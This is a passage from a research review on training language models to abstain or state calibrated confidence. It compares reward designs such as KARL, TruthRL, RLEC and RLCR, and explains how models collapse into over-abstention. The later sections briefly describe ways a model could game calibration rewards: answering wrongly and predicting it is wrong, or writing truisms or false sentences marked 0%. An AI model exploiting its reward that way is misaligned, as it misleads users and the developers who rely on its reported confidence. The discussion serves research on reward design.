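| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3, 43.7 | 76.8, 23.2 | 66.0, 34.0 | 82.4, 17.6 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9, 11.5 | 61.4, 6.3 | 39.0, 4.0 | 71.9, 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7, 16.7 | 67.9, 8.6 | 57.7, 9.5 | 80.0, 10.9 |

Both kinds of abstention training carried over to new subjects and a new question format. Supervised training did worse here. A model fine-tuned with a version of R-Tuning to answer "I don't know" to uncertain questions declined 88% of the science questions and got only 10% right.

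Gao and colleagues present KARL as reducing errors without a loss of accuracy, which is roughly true compared with the untrained model. The right-or-wrong reward is a stricter baseline, because it shows what the same model can achieve with the same training questions. Compared with that baseline, KARL lowers accuracy on Natural Questions by 13.6 points and errors by 27, while TruthRL's reward lowers accuracy by 21.4 points and errors by 32.

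KARL's advantage over TruthRL also depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, Llama scores 26.0 per 100 questions with KARL and 23.4 with TruthRL. On the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B scores 2.1 with KARL and 6.8 with TruthRL.

KARL has no clear threshold, either. If the model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, a group of eight attempts will contain at least one right answer 57% of the time, and abstaining then receives the same penalty as an error. This pushes the model to answer some questions it will usually get wrong.

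### How abstention takes over

Che and colleagues explain in August 2026 why a model may abstain even on questions it can answer. In one of their examples, the model answers half of the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The penalty for an error is 4.5, so answering is worthwhile only when the model is right more than 82% of the time. The average reward is 0.45 for answering an easy question and −3.4 for answering a hard one, so the model should answer the easy half and abstain on the rest. But the decision to answer relies on parameters that all questions share, so the large penalties on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones.

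This pressure should ease once the model has learned to decline the hard questions, but by then it may answer too rarely to relearn to answer the easy ones. If a is the probability of answering, the effect of any reward on the decision is proportional to a(1 − a), which approaches zero as a does. The gains available from answering easy questions therefore have less effect as the model stops answering.

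The KL penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting behaviour, but its gradient contains the same factor and shrinks at the same time. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

To test this, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is convincing evidence that the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering fell just as fast, stayed low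 for about 6,000 steps and then recovered.

The collapse can happen only when the model's average chance of being right on the training questions is below the threshold. This may be why TruthRL has worked in other tests. Its penalty of 1 sets the threshold at only 50%, and the model's average chance of being right would be higher than that on an easier set of questions.

To fix this, Che and colleagues propose removing the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and its reward combines the Brier score with a point for correctness that counts double. After training, the developer withholds answers whose confidence falls below the threshold.

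In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%, and lowered the Brier score from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7-billion-parameter model ended up answering 98% of questions, with 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. But the researchers read the confidence from a probe, so these results don't show that the model would learn to write accurate percentages. The questions were also all short trivia.

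### Following a threshold in the prompt

Training for one fixed penalty produces a model with one fixed level of caution. The stated thresholds of Kalai and colleagues require a single model that adjusts its caution to whatever threshold the user gives. Wu and colleagues tried to train such a model using random thresholds with matching penalties, but its error rate barely changed with the threshold.

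*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces this failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight responses has two wrong answers and six abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the wrong answers score −1.73 after the division and the abstentions score 0.58. A penalty of 9 gives the same scores, because the standard deviation is also nine times as large. The size of the penalty affects the training signal only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these groups were rare.

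Che and colleagues had found a related effect in models that seldom answer. In such models, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, so the model learns a threshold of 50%, whatever threshold the developer intended.

The new method, RLEC, leaves out the division. Without it, large penalties dominate training and make it unstable, so RLEC also multiplies all the rewards for threshold t by (1 − t)ᵇ, with b rising from 0 to 1 during training. At a threshold of 0.9, the reward for a right answer falls from 1 to 0.1 over training, while the penalty for an error shrinks from −9 to −0.9. Answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when p is above t.

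He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems and the modified HotpotQA, then tested it on eight question sets. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responds to the threshold, but its average accuracy falls short when a user asks for 90%. The training reduced the model's ability only slightly. With a threshold of 0, the model got 57.4% of all questions right, compared with 58.2% after training with a right-or-wrong reward.

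The same tests give some of the best evidence on new subjects. The next table shows scores for a 30-billion-parameter model, averaged over thresholds t from 0 to 0.9. A right answer earns 1 − t, an error loses t, and a model that never answers scores 0. For RLCR, the researchers withheld answers whose stated confidence was below the threshold.

| Questions | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|
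| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 0.329 | 0.360 | 0.353 |
| HotpotQA | 0.222 | 0.218 | 0.258 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 0.300 | 0.355 | 0.336 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.026 | 0.123 | 0.112 |
| Specialist knowledge (AA-Omniscience) | −0.198 | −0.173 | −0.015 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA Verified) | −0.309 | −0.311 | −0.132 |

Both methods also helped on academic and scientific questions that were absent from the training. On the last two sets, which test factual recall, every model did worse than one that never answers. RLCR barely helped there, while RLEC helped a good deal, mostly by making the model decline more often, since its answers on SimpleQA were about as far below the requested accuracy as before.

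In the 4-billion-parameter model, RLCR did slightly better than RLEC on both of these sets, so neither method is clearly ahead. The training data may explain the weakness. There are often signs in a model's working that a maths problem is going badly, or in the source texts that something is missing, but there are no such signs when a model recalls an obscure name or date.

### Confidence in long answers

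A paragraph contains many claims, and a single percentage can't cover them all. *Linguistic calibration* is the use of ordinary language, such as "I'm fairly sure" or "I estimate a 30% chance", to convey confidence that matches how often the claims are true. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* defines a model as linguistically calibrated for a given reader if that reader makes calibrated forecasts about related questions after reading its text.

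The definition leads directly to a reward. During training, another language model acts as the reader and forecasts the answer to a question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the correct answer. If a paragraph leads the reader to give a 70% probability that the Alaska purchase happened in 1867, the reward is −0.36. If the paragraph flatly states 1868 and the reader gives 1867 only 1%, the reward is −4.6.

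This log loss needs no extra point for correctness, because the reader forecasts the true answer, which the model can't change. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, the model forecast whether its own answer was right, so it could make that forecast perfect by answering wrongly and predicting that it was wrong. Here, an informative paragraph earns more than a false one, which misleads the reader, or an empty one, which leaves the reader guessing.

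The researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. First, they sampled many paragraphs from it on the same topic and had a stronger model merge them into a summary, with the confidence of each claim based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, the summary would express about 90% confidence in that answer. Fine-tuning on these summaries taught Llama 2 7B to express confidence according to how often its samples agreed. The second stage used reinforcement learning to reduce the reader's log loss on questions from an existing trivia set.

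The resulting model was better calibrated than factuality-trained versions, as described earlier, and this advantage carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies, a task absent from its training. Since the model learned from trivia alone, this is stronger evidence of transfer than exists for most abstention methods. However, the result depends on the reader, since someone who skips over phrases like "I estimate" gains nothing from them.

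Later methods attach confidence to smaller pieces of text. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues in which the model states a confidence for every sentence and each is scored with the log loss. This shows which claim each number refers to, but it brings back an earlier weakness, since the model chooses which sentences are scored. It could get a nearly perfect reward by writing truisms, or false sentences marked 0%. Liu and Wang's method, which trains confidence first and accuracy afterwards, at least gives the model a separate incentive to write true claims.
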